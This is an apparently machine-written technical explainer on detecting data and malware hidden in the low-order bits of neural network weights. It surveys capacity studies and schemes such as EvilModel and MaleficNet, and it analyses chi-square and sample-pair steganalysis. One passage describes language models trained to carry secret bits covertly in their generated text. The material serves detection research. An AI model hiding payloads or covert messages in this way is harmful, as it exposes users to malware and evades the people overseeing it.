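# Detecting payloads hidden in the low-order bits of neural network weights

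## What does it mean to hide data in the low-order bits of weights?

Steganography means hiding data inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody suspects a message. Steganalysis means testing an object for such hidden data. Researchers developed both mainly on digital images, where the eye can't see a change to the last bit of a pixel's color. Neural network weights can hide data in a similar way. Model files often store each weight with more precision than the network needs, so someone who can edit the file can replace the surplus low-order bits with the contents of another file, called the payload, without a visible loss of accuracy. A clean model is one that nobody has tampered with.

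Hidden payloads are mostly a concern in downloaded models. Many developers download large models from public hubs instead of training their own. Hugging Face, one such hub, hosts hundreds of thousands of models. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these hubs distribute models without inspecting the weights.

### How a computer stores a weight

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments, and they are then saved in a file. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has about 60 million weights, and a large language model has billions.

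Most weights are floating-point numbers, which are a binary version of scientific notation. The common 32-bit format, float32, spends 1 bit on the sign, 8 on the exponent and 23 on the fraction, or mantissa. Apart from a few special cases such as zero, the value is

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa / 2^23)

with the exponent and the mantissa both read as whole numbers.

A weight of 0.15625 is stored as 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping the last bit of its mantissa gives 0.156250015, a change of about one part in ten million. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 0.3125, and flipping the highest turns it into roughly 5 × 10^37, which would ruin any calculation that used it. Each mantissa bit counts for half as much as the one to its left, so flipping the rightmost bits, called the low-order bits, changes the weight least.

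Two 16-bit formats are also common, and they have much less mantissa to spare.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | 0.15625 with its last bit flipped | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 0.156250015 | 0.00001% |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.156372 | 0.08% |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.157227 | 0.6% |

The bfloat16 format is float32 with the last 16 bits cut off. Google designed it for machine learning, and many networks run in it without trouble, which strongly suggests that half the bits in each float32 weight are unnecessary.

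### Embedding depth and embedding rate

The embedding depth is the number of low-order bits that the payload overwrites in each weight. The embedding rate is the number of payload bits divided by the total number of bits in the stored weights. A payload that overwrites the low 8 bits of every 32-bit weight has a depth of 8 and a rate of 8/32, or 25%. At that rate, a model with 100 million float32 weights, which takes up 400 MB, can hold 100 MB of hidden data. Overwriting the low 8 bits of a weight of 0.15625 would change it to 0.156254 at most.

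If the payload fills only half of the weights, the depth is still 8 bits but the rate drops to 12.5%. For a detector, the depth determines which bits hold the evidence and the rate determines how much evidence there is. The effect of a given rate also depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a rate of 25% spread over every weight takes 4 of each weight's 16 bits, which is more than half of the mantissa.

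### How much of a weight is spare

A simple way to measure how many low-order bits can hold hidden data is to overwrite the lowest bits of the weights, test the model, and repeat with more bits until accuracy falls. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, tried this on eight small models and found that they could use 18 to 22 bits of each 32-bit weight. Three later studies were more systematic. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested three networks, *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models, and *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (Mei and Stamp, 2025) tested nine. Mark Stamp of San José State University co-wrote all three, so they are not fully independent.

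| Study | Task | Spare bits of each 32-bit weight |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Recognizing objects and faces; sorting text | Image networks 18 to 22; text classifiers 22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Telling ten malware families apart | Multilayer perceptron 21; convolutional network 22; Transformer 24 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The same ten families | Multilayer perceptron 19; convolutional network, DenseNet121, Xception and ACGAN 20; VGG16 21; logistic regression 22; LSTM 24; InceptionV3 25; support vector machine 27 |
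| Mei and Stamp | Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes | ResNet101 and DenseNet121 18; ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt 19; InceptionV3 and VGG16 20; AlexNet 24 |

Most of the models in the table are image classifiers. The multilayer perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network, the LSTM is a network for sequences, and the Transformer is the design used in today's language models. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are older methods with a single layer of weights.

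The range of 19 to 27 bits comes from Agrawal and colleagues. They filled the low-order bits with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, raised the depth one bit at a time, and stopped at the last depth before accuracy had fallen by 1%. A float32 number has a 23-bit mantissa, so in the five table entries above 23, the overwriting extended into the exponent. At 27 bits, each weight in the support vector machine keeps only its sign and top four exponent bits. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the standard training algorithm for such machines, which relies on limited precision being enough. An easy task probably helps too, since the Transformer that Zhang and colleagues tested had a perfect score on the malware families before they overwrote anything.

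The number of bits that can be overwritten also depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. The table lists the multilayer perceptron twice, at 21 bits and at 19, but both figures come from the same model and the same results. The model starts at an accuracy of about 0.84. Zhang and colleagues got 21 by counting the bits they could overwrite before accuracy fell below 0.80, while Agrawal and colleagues got 19 by applying their 1% rule.

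The ImageNet figures are probably the best guide to ordinary image models, since choosing among 1,000 classes leaves less room for error than choosing among ten. Except for AlexNet's, they fall between 18 and 20 bits. Mei and Stamp wanted smaller, more efficient models, so they set the low-order bits to zero instead of filling them with data. A payload would leave a mixture of ones and zeros there, but the largest possible error per weight is the same either way, so the difference is unlikely to change the figures much.

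One result goes against this pattern. Agrawal and colleagues retrained only the last layers of four models that other people had already trained on ImageNet, and the figures in the table cover only those retrained weights. When they overwrote the older weights of InceptionV3 instead, accuracy fell by about 1% at 15 bits and collapsed at 16, which leaves 14 bits spare. Mei and Stamp found 20 spare bits for InceptionV3 on ImageNet itself. Neither study explains the difference, but it shows that the number of spare bits in one architecture can vary considerably depending on which weights are overwritten and what the model is for.

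The most recent evidence on Transformers comes from Foundjem and colleagues, who hid two files in four models, including the language models BERT and RoBERTa, at depths from 4 to 23 bits. They measured no meaningful loss of accuracy up to 16 bits and a slight loss from 19 bits upward. The largest loss was 0.78%, or four more wrong answers on the 512 examples they used to test each model. Only the larger file caused any measurable loss. Foundjem and colleagues attribute this to its nearly random contents, but it was also almost 70 times as big as the other file and so changed many more weights. Even so, at a depth of 19 bits it would fill just under four million of the roughly 85 million weights in the part of BERT they targeted. This is a milder test than overwriting every weight, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the 18 to 20 bits from ImageNet.

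All of these measurements are on 32-bit weights. Foundjem and colleagues leave tests of 16-bit formats to future work, but they calculate that 5 bits of each float16 weight would give BERT room for about 53 MB. Roughly, a float32 model that can lose 19 of its 23 mantissa bits needs the other 4, so it could spare 6 of the 10 mantissa bits in float16 and 3 of the 7 in bfloat16. The highest workable embedding rate would then fall from 59% in float32 to 38% in float16 and 19% in bfloat16. Many large language models now come in bfloat16, so the very large capacities in this literature probably overstate how much data they can hide, although 19% of a many-gigabyte file is still a lot of space.

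### From stolen training data to hidden malware

Song and colleagues studied a form of data theft in which a company trains a model on its private records using someone else's code, then publishes the model. Whoever wrote the code never saw the records but can now read them out of the weights. One of their text classifiers leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without becoming less accurate.

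Tao Liu and colleagues then turned to malware, presenting StegoNet in 2020. *EvilModel* (2021), by Zhi Wang, Chaoge Liu and Xiang Cui, summarizes StegoNet as showing that large models could carry large malicious files without performing worse, while small models got sharply worse as the file grew. Wang, Liu and Cui fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB AlexNet, an embedding rate of about 21%, which lowered the model's accuracy by about 1%. They reached a rate of slightly more than 48% in a sequel the following year.

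MaleficNet, by Briland Hitaj and colleagues, followed in 2022. It reported little or no loss of performance, and that both malware scanners and statistical tests had missed the payload. The second finding is poor evidence about tests aimed at plain overwriting, because it comes from the scheme's designers and because MaleficNet does not simply swap low-order bits for payload bits.

Sources also differ on how well ordinary antivirus software detects the hidden malware. *A new security threat to AI models*, an article from SRI, the research institute where Hitaj works, describes the schemes before MaleficNet as easy for antivirus software to catch. Agrawal and colleagues write that none of the antivirus systems tried on EvilModel's AlexNet found the malware. The two claims may be based on different scanners or files.

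*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) describes storing a payload in the order of a model's weights instead of in their low-order bits. A test of those bits alone could easily miss it.

### What a detector might be looking for

"Something hidden in the weights" can mean a hidden file, a suspicious placement of weights before rounding, or a hidden behavior. These leave different traces, so a test built for one may miss the others.

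Running a model does not reassemble or execute a file hidden in its weights. The network only multiplies by weights that are slightly off. Separate software has to read out the bits, put them back in order and run the result. In *Stegomalware*, Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021) use the title word for malware hidden inside an innocent carrier, and they concentrate on images, the carrier they found attackers using most. Since a file hidden in weights plays no part in the model's own calculations, a detector can ignore what the model does and check whether the stored low-order bits look like those of a clean model, which requires knowing what clean low-order bits look like.

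Where weights lie matters because of quantization, which rounds them to a small set of allowed values to save memory. Suppose the allowed values are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. A weight of 0.03 rounds to 0, and a weight of 0.07 rounds to 0.1. Every weight between −0.05 and 0.05 rounds to 0. That range is the quantization cell of 0, and its edges are quantization boundaries. Each rounded weight can be stored in two bits instead of the 32 used by float32. Practical schemes allow more values, up to 256 with 8 bits per weight.

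Weights of 0.0499 and 0.0501 are practically the same before quantization, and the model works equally well with either. After quantization, one is 0 and the other is 0.1. Someone who chooses which side of the boundaries the weights fall on can therefore influence what the quantized model does, while the original shows little sign of it. A detector can look for an unusual pattern in where weights sit within their cells. An ordinary payload is unlikely to produce such a pattern. At a depth of 8 bits, it moves a weight near 0.05 by less than a millionth, so it will almost never carry a weight across a boundary, and rounding to three values would erase it.

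A hidden behavior is something a person has made the model do under a secret condition, and it doesn't require a file stored in the weights. Alongside their work on low-order bits, Song and colleagues built an early example, a classifier that judged gender from photographs normally but answered certain artificial inputs with labels that encoded its training data. Each answer gave them one bit, and from these bits they reconstructed 17 complete face images. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) examines language models trained to carry 32 secret bits in the text they produce. Across several models, 96.8% to 97.8% of the bits were recovered correctly, and 37.5% to 61.5% of the texts carried all 32 without an error.

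Behavior of this kind has to depend on the parts of the weights that affect the output. If a model gives the same answers after someone overwrites the lowest 16 bits of each weight, its behavior doesn't come from those bits, and a test that examines only those bits won't detect it.

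## What do the low-order bits of a clean model look like?

If someone trains a model in float32 and saves it without rounding, the last bits of its weights look like coin flips. The weights are far from random, because training has fitted them to data. But float32 records each weight much more finely than the task requires, and nothing in training favors a 0 or a 1 in the last bit.

Nearly every adult is between 1 and 2.5 meters tall, so the first digit of an adult's height in meters is easy to guess. But in a list of heights to the nearest billionth of a meter, the digits 0 to 9 would each appear about equally often in the last place.

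### Why the last bits are nearly even

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, surveyed the language models on Hugging Face and found that the weights of base models typically had a standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.05, so a weight of 0.02 is ordinary. It lies between 2^−6 (about 0.016) and 2^−5 (about 0.031), where float32 has 2^23 (8.4 million) values, spaced about two billionths apart. The last bit alternates between 0 and 1 from one value to the next, so it is about equally likely to be either if neighboring values are about equally likely.

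Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. For a weight w and its neighbor w + h, where h is the gap, the ratio of their likelihoods is

p(w + h) / p(w) ≈ 1 − wh/σ²

When w and σ are both 0.02, the ratio differs from 1 by about one part in ten million. Detecting a bias that small would take hundreds of trillions of weights. Any curve that is smooth on the scale of billionths gives much the same answer as the bell curve.

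The upper mantissa bits are less even because they divide the range more coarsely. If σ is a power of two, the top mantissa bit shows whether a weight between σ and 2σ is in the lower or upper half of that range. Under a bell curve, about two-thirds of the weights in that range are in the lower half. Each successive bit divides the range more finely and is closer to evenly split. A bfloat16 mantissa has only seven stored bits, and neighboring values near 0.02 differ in likelihood by about 0.6%, so its last bit is still close to even, but much less so than in float32.

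Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LCT*, calculated the entropy of values that follow a bell curve and are rounded to bfloat16. Entropy is the average number of bits that an ideal code would need, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a bit that is always 0 has none. The sign and mantissa together have 7.92 bits of entropy out of a possible 8, while the exponent has only 2.55 out of 8. The size of the weights makes little difference to these figures. *The Entropy of Floating-Point Numbers* (2026) predicts that multiplying all the values by a constant leaves the entropy of the stored numbers unchanged. Doubling every weight, for instance, normally changes only the exponents.

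The argument holds only if the weights are spread over many allowed values. If all of a layer's bfloat16 weights lay within 0.01 of 1, they could take only four values, and their low-order bits could easily be unevenly distributed.

### Counting the weights that a payload leaves unchanged

In *Steganalysis of AI Models LSB Attacks*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2023) looked at the low-order bits of small image classifiers trained on four datasets. They overwrote the last n bits of every weight, for each n from 1 to 23, with a malware file repeated to fill the available space. Then they counted the weights that stayed the same. Some always do, because the payload bits can happen to match the bits they replace.

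On average, the share of unchanged weights halved with each added bit. Fair coin flips would produce the same pattern, because a weight stays unchanged at a depth of d bits only if all d bits match, which has a probability of 1/2^d. This leaves half of the weights unchanged at a depth of 1 bit and one in 256 at 8 bits.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Let p be the probability that an existing bit is 1 and q the probability that a payload bit is 1. If the two are independent, they match with probability

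pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

If q is 1/2, the answer is 1/2 for any p. A payload with evenly distributed bits, such as a compressed file, would therefore produce the same halving even in a model whose low-order bits were all zero. Gilkarov and Dubin took their malware from a public collection and treated the choice of file as unimportant. Their result is consistent with nearly random low-order bits, but it can't show that the bits are nearly random.

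### What compression reveals

Better evidence comes from work on compressing model files. A lossless compressor shortens a file by exploiting its patterns and can restore it exactly, but it can't shorten a string of fair coin flips because they have no pattern to exploit.

*ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) separated the exponent of each weight from the remaining bits, split those bits into bytes, and compressed each group separately with Huffman coding, which gives shorter codes to more common byte values. The table shows each group's compressed size as a percentage of its original size for six float32 models.

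| Model | Exponent | Sign and top 7 mantissa bits | Middle 8 mantissa bits | Last 8 mantissa bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 32.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo | 32.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| wav2vec | 33.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 33.9% | 95.6% | 37.5% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | 33.1% | 100% | 45.9% | 13.4% |
| T5 Base | 34.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, the exponents compressed to a third of their size and the last 16 bits didn't compress at all. Hershcovitch and colleagues describe this as the usual case. A float32 file of this kind compresses to about 83% of its original size, and all of the saving comes from the exponents. The other three models have patterned low-order bits, for reasons unrelated to hidden data.

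Data that Huffman coding can't compress isn't necessarily random. Huffman coding uses only the frequency of each byte value, so it would miss a pattern that ran across many weights. It also misses slight imbalances in those frequencies, because each code has to be a whole number of bits long. The calculation by Zhu and colleagues allows a saving of about 1% on the sign and mantissa in bfloat16, but Hershcovitch and colleagues saved 0.1% on Llama 3.1 and nothing on Mistral. They also tried compressors that search for repeated sequences, but these gave no benefit on most models. Shuffling the weights made almost no difference to how well the exponents compressed, which suggests that the order of the weights contains little usable pattern, at least in the exponents.

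Most later work is on large language models in bfloat16. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, measured entropy directly in several recent models, and found that the sign and mantissa came close to their full width while the exponent had about 2.6 bits. Other measurements of the exponent agree:

- *ZipServ* (2026) gives 2.57 to 2.74 bits for models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.
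- Zhu and colleagues found 2.58 to 2.70 bits in Nemotron-H-8B.
- *To Compress or Not?* (2025) reports typical values of 2 to 3 bits across language models, image-generating diffusion models and models that combine text with other media.

These figures are close to the 2.55 bits that a bell curve predicts. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, predicts 2.83. Real weights therefore seem to follow a smooth curve of roughly the expected shape, at least on a coarse scale. But exponents can't show fine-scale structure. T5's exponents compress about as well as BERT's, even though T5's last 16 bits are all zero and BERT's are nearly random.

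Newer compressors still focus on the exponent. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) extends the approach to 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, and *NeuralZip* (2026) makes it faster. This work supports the view that mantissas can't be compressed much, but it provides almost no evidence about the last bits of float32 weights, which bfloat16 doesn't have. The direct evidence on those bits comes from a few models.

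### Ordinary causes of patterned low-order bits

The low-order bits of a clean model can look unusual, probably most often because the weights were converted from another number format. Converting bfloat16 weights to float32 sets the last 16 bits of each weight to zero, and converting float16 weights to float32 sets the last 13 to zero.

The table shows both cases. T5's last two bytes compress to nothing, as they would if the weights had once been in bfloat16. In XLM-RoBERTa, the last byte compresses to nothing and the middle one to 37.5%, or three-eighths, of its size. This is as expected if the weights had once been in float16, because thirteen zeros would fill the last byte and five bits of the middle one, leaving three bits that vary.

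CLIP looks like a mixture of ordinary float32 weights and weights converted from float16. If 13.4% were ordinary float32, the last byte would shrink to 13.4% of its size and the middle byte to 45.9%, which are the measured values. Hershcovitch and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Conversion can leave a trace in 16-bit files too. When bfloat16 weights are converted to float16, the last three mantissa bits are usually zero. Hershcovitch and colleagues think Llama 2 13B and Tulu 7B were converted this way. The lower bytes of those models compressed to about 69% of their original size, while those of two ordinary float16 models didn't compress.

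Nobody seems to have measured how many float32 files on public hubs contain converted weights. Hershcovitch and colleagues write that most models are of the ordinary kind, but they give no count. In a list of eight heavily downloaded models from October 2024, four were rounded, including the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues counted formats across the hub and found that float32 was the most common by number of models and bfloat16 by storage space. However, they counted by file format, so their float32 total includes converted models.

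Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) come closest to an estimate in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*. They examined 900 models that they had collected from Hugging Face in 2022. In 11.56% of them, more than 99% of the weights had the same value as another weight in the same model. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 different values, so nearly every weight in a converted model with millions of weights shares its value with another.

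Some repetition is normal even in float32. The format has about 17 million values with magnitudes between 0.03 and 0.06, counting both signs, and a model with 100 million weights could easily have 30 million of them in that range. But a repetition rate above 99% is more than chance would usually produce in models of the sizes Su and colleagues sampled. They didn't trace the cause, and some of these models may have been quantized or openly stored in float16. The 11.56% is therefore a rough guide to how common heavy rounding was in 2022, and it doesn't measure conversion specifically.

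#### Weights restored after quantization

Someone who quantizes a model may later convert it back to an ordinary format. The restored weights still take only the values that quantization allowed. If those values were −0.1, 0 and 0.1, the last 8 bits of every float32 weight would be either 11001101 or 00000000.

Practical quantization schemes store whole numbers and multiply each block of them by a scale factor. The low-order bits of the products can look irregular, but the same few patterns recur throughout a block. If the scale factor is a float16 number and the whole numbers have 8 bits including the sign, each product has at most 18 significant bits. A float32 number holds 24, so at least the last six would be zero.

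The frequency of restored models is also unknown. Wang and colleagues found that GGUF, a file format for quantized models, was one of two formats that together accounted for more than 90% of storage on Hugging Face in 2025. That shows how common quantized models are, but not how many have been restored, because a restored model is no longer stored as GGUF.

#### Pruned weights

Pruning removes the weights that matter least, usually by setting them to exactly zero. Every bit of a float32 weight pruned this way is 0, except possibly the sign bit. If half of the weights in an otherwise ordinary model are pruned, the last bit will be 0 in about 75% of all its weights.

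None of these surveys counts pruned models. Su and colleagues pruned their 900 models as an experiment in saving space, so their results don't show how many were already pruned when they were uploaded to the hub.

#### Constant tables

Model files also contain tables that training never changes, such as the integers that number word positions in a text. In Su and colleagues' sample, two integer types accounted for 1.4% of layers but only about 0.5% of storage space, and nearly all of these layers were duplicates.

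A detector can skip integer tables because the file records each table's type. Constants stored as floating-point numbers are harder to spot by type alone. A float32 table of ones, for example, has the same type label as a trained layer, but its mantissa bits are all zero. Su and colleagues don't count such tables separately.

### Why a test needs the model's history

Nearly random low-order bits are normal in BERT, but in a copy of T5 supposed to be identical to the published one, they would mean that somebody had changed the file. A test that examines only the bits can't distinguish these cases.

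The change may also have a harmless cause. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that rounded models soon lose their patterns during further training (fine-tuning). They class RoBERTa as rounded, yet three versions that other people had fine-tuned on tweets compressed to an average of 83.7% of their original size, about the same as an ordinary float32 model. Random-looking bits are therefore normal in models fine-tuned from RoBERTa.

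Wang and colleagues classed more than 99% of the language models on Hugging Face as fine-tuned. When they compared bfloat16 models with their base models, most of the differing bits were in the lower part of the mantissa. Because a payload would change the same bits, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base is of limited help in detecting it.

Patterns are also ambiguous. The usual encoding for plain English text starts every byte with a 0 bit, so an uncompressed payload such as the *Alice* text that Agrawal and colleagues used would leave a regular pattern in a model whose low-order bits had been nearly random. A compressed or encrypted payload would be much harder to distinguish from the original bits.

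To interpret the bits, a tester has to know which format the model was trained in, whether anyone has rounded it, and whether anyone has trained it since. The file gives only its current format, and Wang and colleagues found that some fine-tuned models lack documentation identifying them as fine-tuned. Without this history, a detector's false-positive rate will depend heavily on which models it examines. This is a particular problem for the chi-square test from image steganalysis, which treats evenly distributed last bits as a sign of hidden data. The CLIP figures suggest that the history can vary even within a single file, so testing each layer separately is safer than pooling all the weights.

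## Can the chi-square test and sample-pair analysis find a payload in weights?

The chi-square test and sample-pair analysis are standard tests for data hidden in the last bits of an image. Neither is likely to work on ordinary float32 weights, because both treat a kind of randomness as the sign of a payload, and the last bits of clean float32 weights are already random in that way. They are more likely to work on weights whose low-order bits should follow a known pattern, and perhaps on large bfloat16 models. Most of these conclusions come from calculation, because researchers have hardly ever run these tests on weights.

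### How the chi-square test works

A grayscale image usually stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Overwriting the last bit of 100 or 101 can only produce 100 or 101. The 256 values therefore form 128 such pairs, and a payload in the last bits can change a pixel only to the other value in its pair.

In a clean image, the two values often have different counts. Suppose 600 pixels have the value 100 and 400 have the value 101. If random payload bits replace the last bit of all 1,000 pixels, about 500 will have each value. The total for the pair stays at 1,000, so an analyst can calculate the even split without seeing the original image. Westfeld and Pfitzmann presented a test based on this effect at a workshop in 1999 and published it in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (2000).

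For each pair i, let nᵢ be the number of pixels with the even value and eᵢ be half of the pair's total. The test adds up the squared differences between them:

χ² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ

The clean pair above contributes (600 − 500)² / 500 = 20 to the sum. If the counts after embedding are 505 and 495, the pair contributes 0.05. A small sum therefore suggests a payload, whereas most chi-square tests look for a large sum. The analyst then uses the chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are pairs, to find the probability of a sum at least as large as the one observed. A probability near 1 suggests a payload, and one near 0 suggests a clean image.

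The test is weaker when the payload is small. Pak (2013), in *IDC Lecture 15*, gives the expected counts when only a share r of the pixels carry payload bits. For the example pair, the expected count of the even value is

(1 − r/2) × 600 + (r/2) × 400 = 600 − 100r

With this count, the pair contributes 20(1 − r)². A payload in half of the pixels reduces the contribution from 20 to 5, but a payload in a tenth of them reduces it only to 16.2. An analyst who doesn't know the clean figure was 20 would learn little from 16.2. The test works best when the payload fills one continuous stretch of the image, because the analyst can then test that stretch alone.

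### Why clean float32 weights look altered

Suppose a tester groups the float32 weights of a clean model by their last few bits and finds 501 weights with one pattern and 499 with the pattern that differs only in the last bit. The pair contributes (501 − 500)² / 500 = 0.002, less than the 0.05 from the image with a payload. A lower value is usually read as a stronger sign of hidden data, so the clean model would look more suspicious than the altered image.

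Adding a random payload would not measurably change the test's result. The number of heads in 1,000 fair coin flips typically differs from 500 by about 16, so a pair of this size contributes about 0.5 on average, both before and after embedding. The real imbalance in the last bit of ordinary float32 weights is far too small to affect these figures. The test would flag nearly every such model, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help because clean and altered models would get the same scores.

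The tester could instead pair complete weight values, as analysts do with pixel values. But float32 has so many possible values that, in a small model, most pairs would contain one weight or none. A pair with one weight has counts of 1 and 0, compared with an expected 0.5, and contributes exactly 0.5 to the sum whichever value the weight has. The sum would then depend on the number of weights and not on their last bits.

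Color images raise a similar problem because 24 bits per pixel allow 16.8 million colors, more than most pictures have pixels. In *Detecting Low Embedding Rates*, Westfeld used hash functions to merge the colors into fewer categories, and one of these functions made payloads of about 0.2 bits per pixel detectable. Merging weight values would also give larger counts per category, but it can't create an imbalance in the last bits if they don't already have one.

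The result is different for bfloat16, where neighboring values are much farther apart. In a model with a billion weights that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 3 million weights would fall on a given pair of neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.02. Because the curve slopes downward there, the smaller value would be about 0.6% more common than the larger one, so each count would be about 4,500 away from an even split. The pair would add about 14 to the chi-square statistic in the clean model, but only about 0.5 after a random payload had replaced the last bit of every weight.

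This suggests that the chi-square test could detect a full payload in a large bfloat16 model. Nobody seems to have tried it. Real models contain many layers with different standard deviations, which would change the size of the imbalance but probably wouldn't remove it. A small payload would still be hard to detect, for the same reason as in an image.

### How sample-pair analysis works

The chi-square test ignores pixel positions, but sample-pair analysis compares neighboring pixels to estimate how many carry payload bits. *Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis* (Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang, 2003) starts from a symmetry in clean images. When two neighboring pixels differ by 1, the larger value may be odd, as with 100 and 101, or even, as with 101 and 102. An ordinary picture favors neither case, so both should be about equally common.

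A payload upsets this balance. The numbers 100 and 101 differ only in their last bit, so overwriting their last bits leaves them either equal or 1 apart. But 101 and 102 also differ in their higher bits. Overwriting their last bits can turn them into 100 and 102, 101 and 103, or 100 and 103, so the difference can grow to 2 or 3.

The table gives counts for five sets of pairs of neighboring pixels, using the labels of Dumitrescu and colleagues. The clean counts are invented, and the last column shows the expected counts after 20% of the pixels receive random payload bits.

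| Set | Neighboring values | Example | Clean | With payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | Equal | 100 and 100 | 1,000 | 964 |
| Y1 | Differ by 1, odd value larger | 100 and 101 | 800 | 836 |
| X1 | Differ by 1, even value larger | 101 and 102 | 800 | 761 |
| D2 | Differ by 2 | 100 and 102 | 1,200 | 1,218 |
| Y3 | Differ by 3, odd value larger | 100 and 103 | 500 | 521 |

Half of the payload bits match the bits they replace, so a payload in 20% of the pixels changes 10% of the pixels. For any two neighbors, there is an 81% chance that neither changes, a 9% chance that a given one changes alone, and a 1% chance that both change. X1 therefore keeps 81% of its 800 pairs and gains 9% of the 1,200 in D2 and 1% of the 500 in Y3, for a total of 648 + 108 + 5 = 761.

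Pairs move between D0 and Y1, or among X1, D2 and Y3, but never from one of these groups to the other. The group totals, which Dumitrescu and colleagues call C0 and C1, stay at 1,800 and 2,500. An analyst has only the counts in the last column, but can work backward from them by assuming that X1 and Y1 were equal in the clean image. This gives a quadratic equation for r, the share of pixels that carry payload bits:

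(2C0 − C1) r²/4 − (2D0 − D2 + 2Y1 − 2X1) r/2 + (Y1 − X1) = 0

With the counts from the table, it becomes

275r² − 430r + 75 = 0

The solutions are 0.2 and about 1.36. Dumitrescu and colleagues prove that the smaller solution is the right one under mild conditions, and here it recovers the 20% exactly. They add up the sets over a range of differences to make the estimate more stable, because real images don't match the assumption as closely.

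They tested the method on 29 images, with payload bits scattered at random over 0% to 20% of the pixels. The average error was 2.3 percentage points. When they flagged every image with an estimate above 1.8%, they wrongly flagged 4 of the 29 clean images (13.8%). They missed 11% of the images with a 3% payload and none with a payload of 5% or more. This is good performance on small payloads, though 29 images are too few to measure a false-positive rate precisely.

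#### RS analysis

RS analysis, which Fridrich, Goljan and Du published in 2001, uses a similar idea on small groups of pixels. It changes some pixels in each group by 1 and checks whether the group becomes rougher ("regular") or smoother ("singular"). Roughness is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels.

The pixel values 39, 38, 40 and 41 have a roughness of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Flipping the last bits of the first and third gives 38, 38, 41 and 41, with a roughness of 3, so the group is singular. The analyst also makes a shifted change that swaps 39 with 40, 41 with 42, and so on. Changing the same two pixels this way gives 40, 38, 39 and 41, with a roughness of 5, so the group is regular under the shifted change.

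Across a whole clean image, both kinds of change should produce about the same numbers of regular and singular groups. A payload makes the numbers diverge, and the size of the gap can be used to estimate the payload's length. Dumitrescu and colleagues show that, for groups of two pixels, RS analysis depends on essentially the same symmetry as their method. The two methods performed almost identically on their 29 images.

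### Do neighboring weights resemble each other?

Neighboring pixels usually show parts of the same surface, so their values tend to be close, but neighboring weights in a file mostly have no such connection. Reordering the neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so the order in the file is largely arbitrary. This fits the finding by Hershcovitch and colleagues that shuffling the weights barely affected how well the exponents compressed. There are probably exceptions, such as the first layer of an image network, where neighboring weights in a filter apply to neighboring pixels and often form smooth patterns.

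Sample-pair analysis doesn't strictly require correlated neighbors, but they make it much more accurate. Dumitrescu and colleagues show that the possible error depends on the ratio

e = 2 × (total imbalance between the X and Y sets) / (2D0 − D)

where D is the number of pairs at the first even difference beyond the range that the analyst has added up. A clean image never has a perfect balance between the X and Y sets, so the numerator isn't zero. If most neighbors have similar values, D0 is much larger than D, the denominator is large, and the imbalance matters little. If the differences are spread widely, D0 and D are small and the same imbalance can ruin the estimate.

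The spread depends on the correlation ρ between neighbors. If single values have standard deviation σ, the difference between two neighbors has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

In an image with a σ of 50 and a correlation of 0.98, neighboring pixels typically differ by about 10 brightness levels. For neighboring float32 weights with a σ of 0.02 to typically differ by 10 float32 steps, their correlation would have to be above 0.999999999999. Even in the smooth filters of an image network, the correlation is far lower.

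If float32 weights are unrelated and follow a bell curve, a model with 100 million of them should have only one or two pairs of equal neighbors, so sample-pair analysis would have almost nothing to count. The same calculation gives about 90,000 equal pairs in bfloat16. That may be enough for a rough estimate, but the pair counts for unrelated weights would fall slowly as the difference between neighbors grows, so the estimate would probably be much less precise than in an image.

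A tester could get larger counts by treating the last byte of each float32 weight as if it were a pixel. In an ordinary clean model, these bytes are spread almost evenly from 0 to 255 and have little to do with their neighbors. Out of 65,536 neighboring pairs, the expected counts are 256 in D0, 256 in Y1, 254 in X1, 508 in D2 and 254 in Y3. The equation becomes

2r² − 4r + 2 = 0

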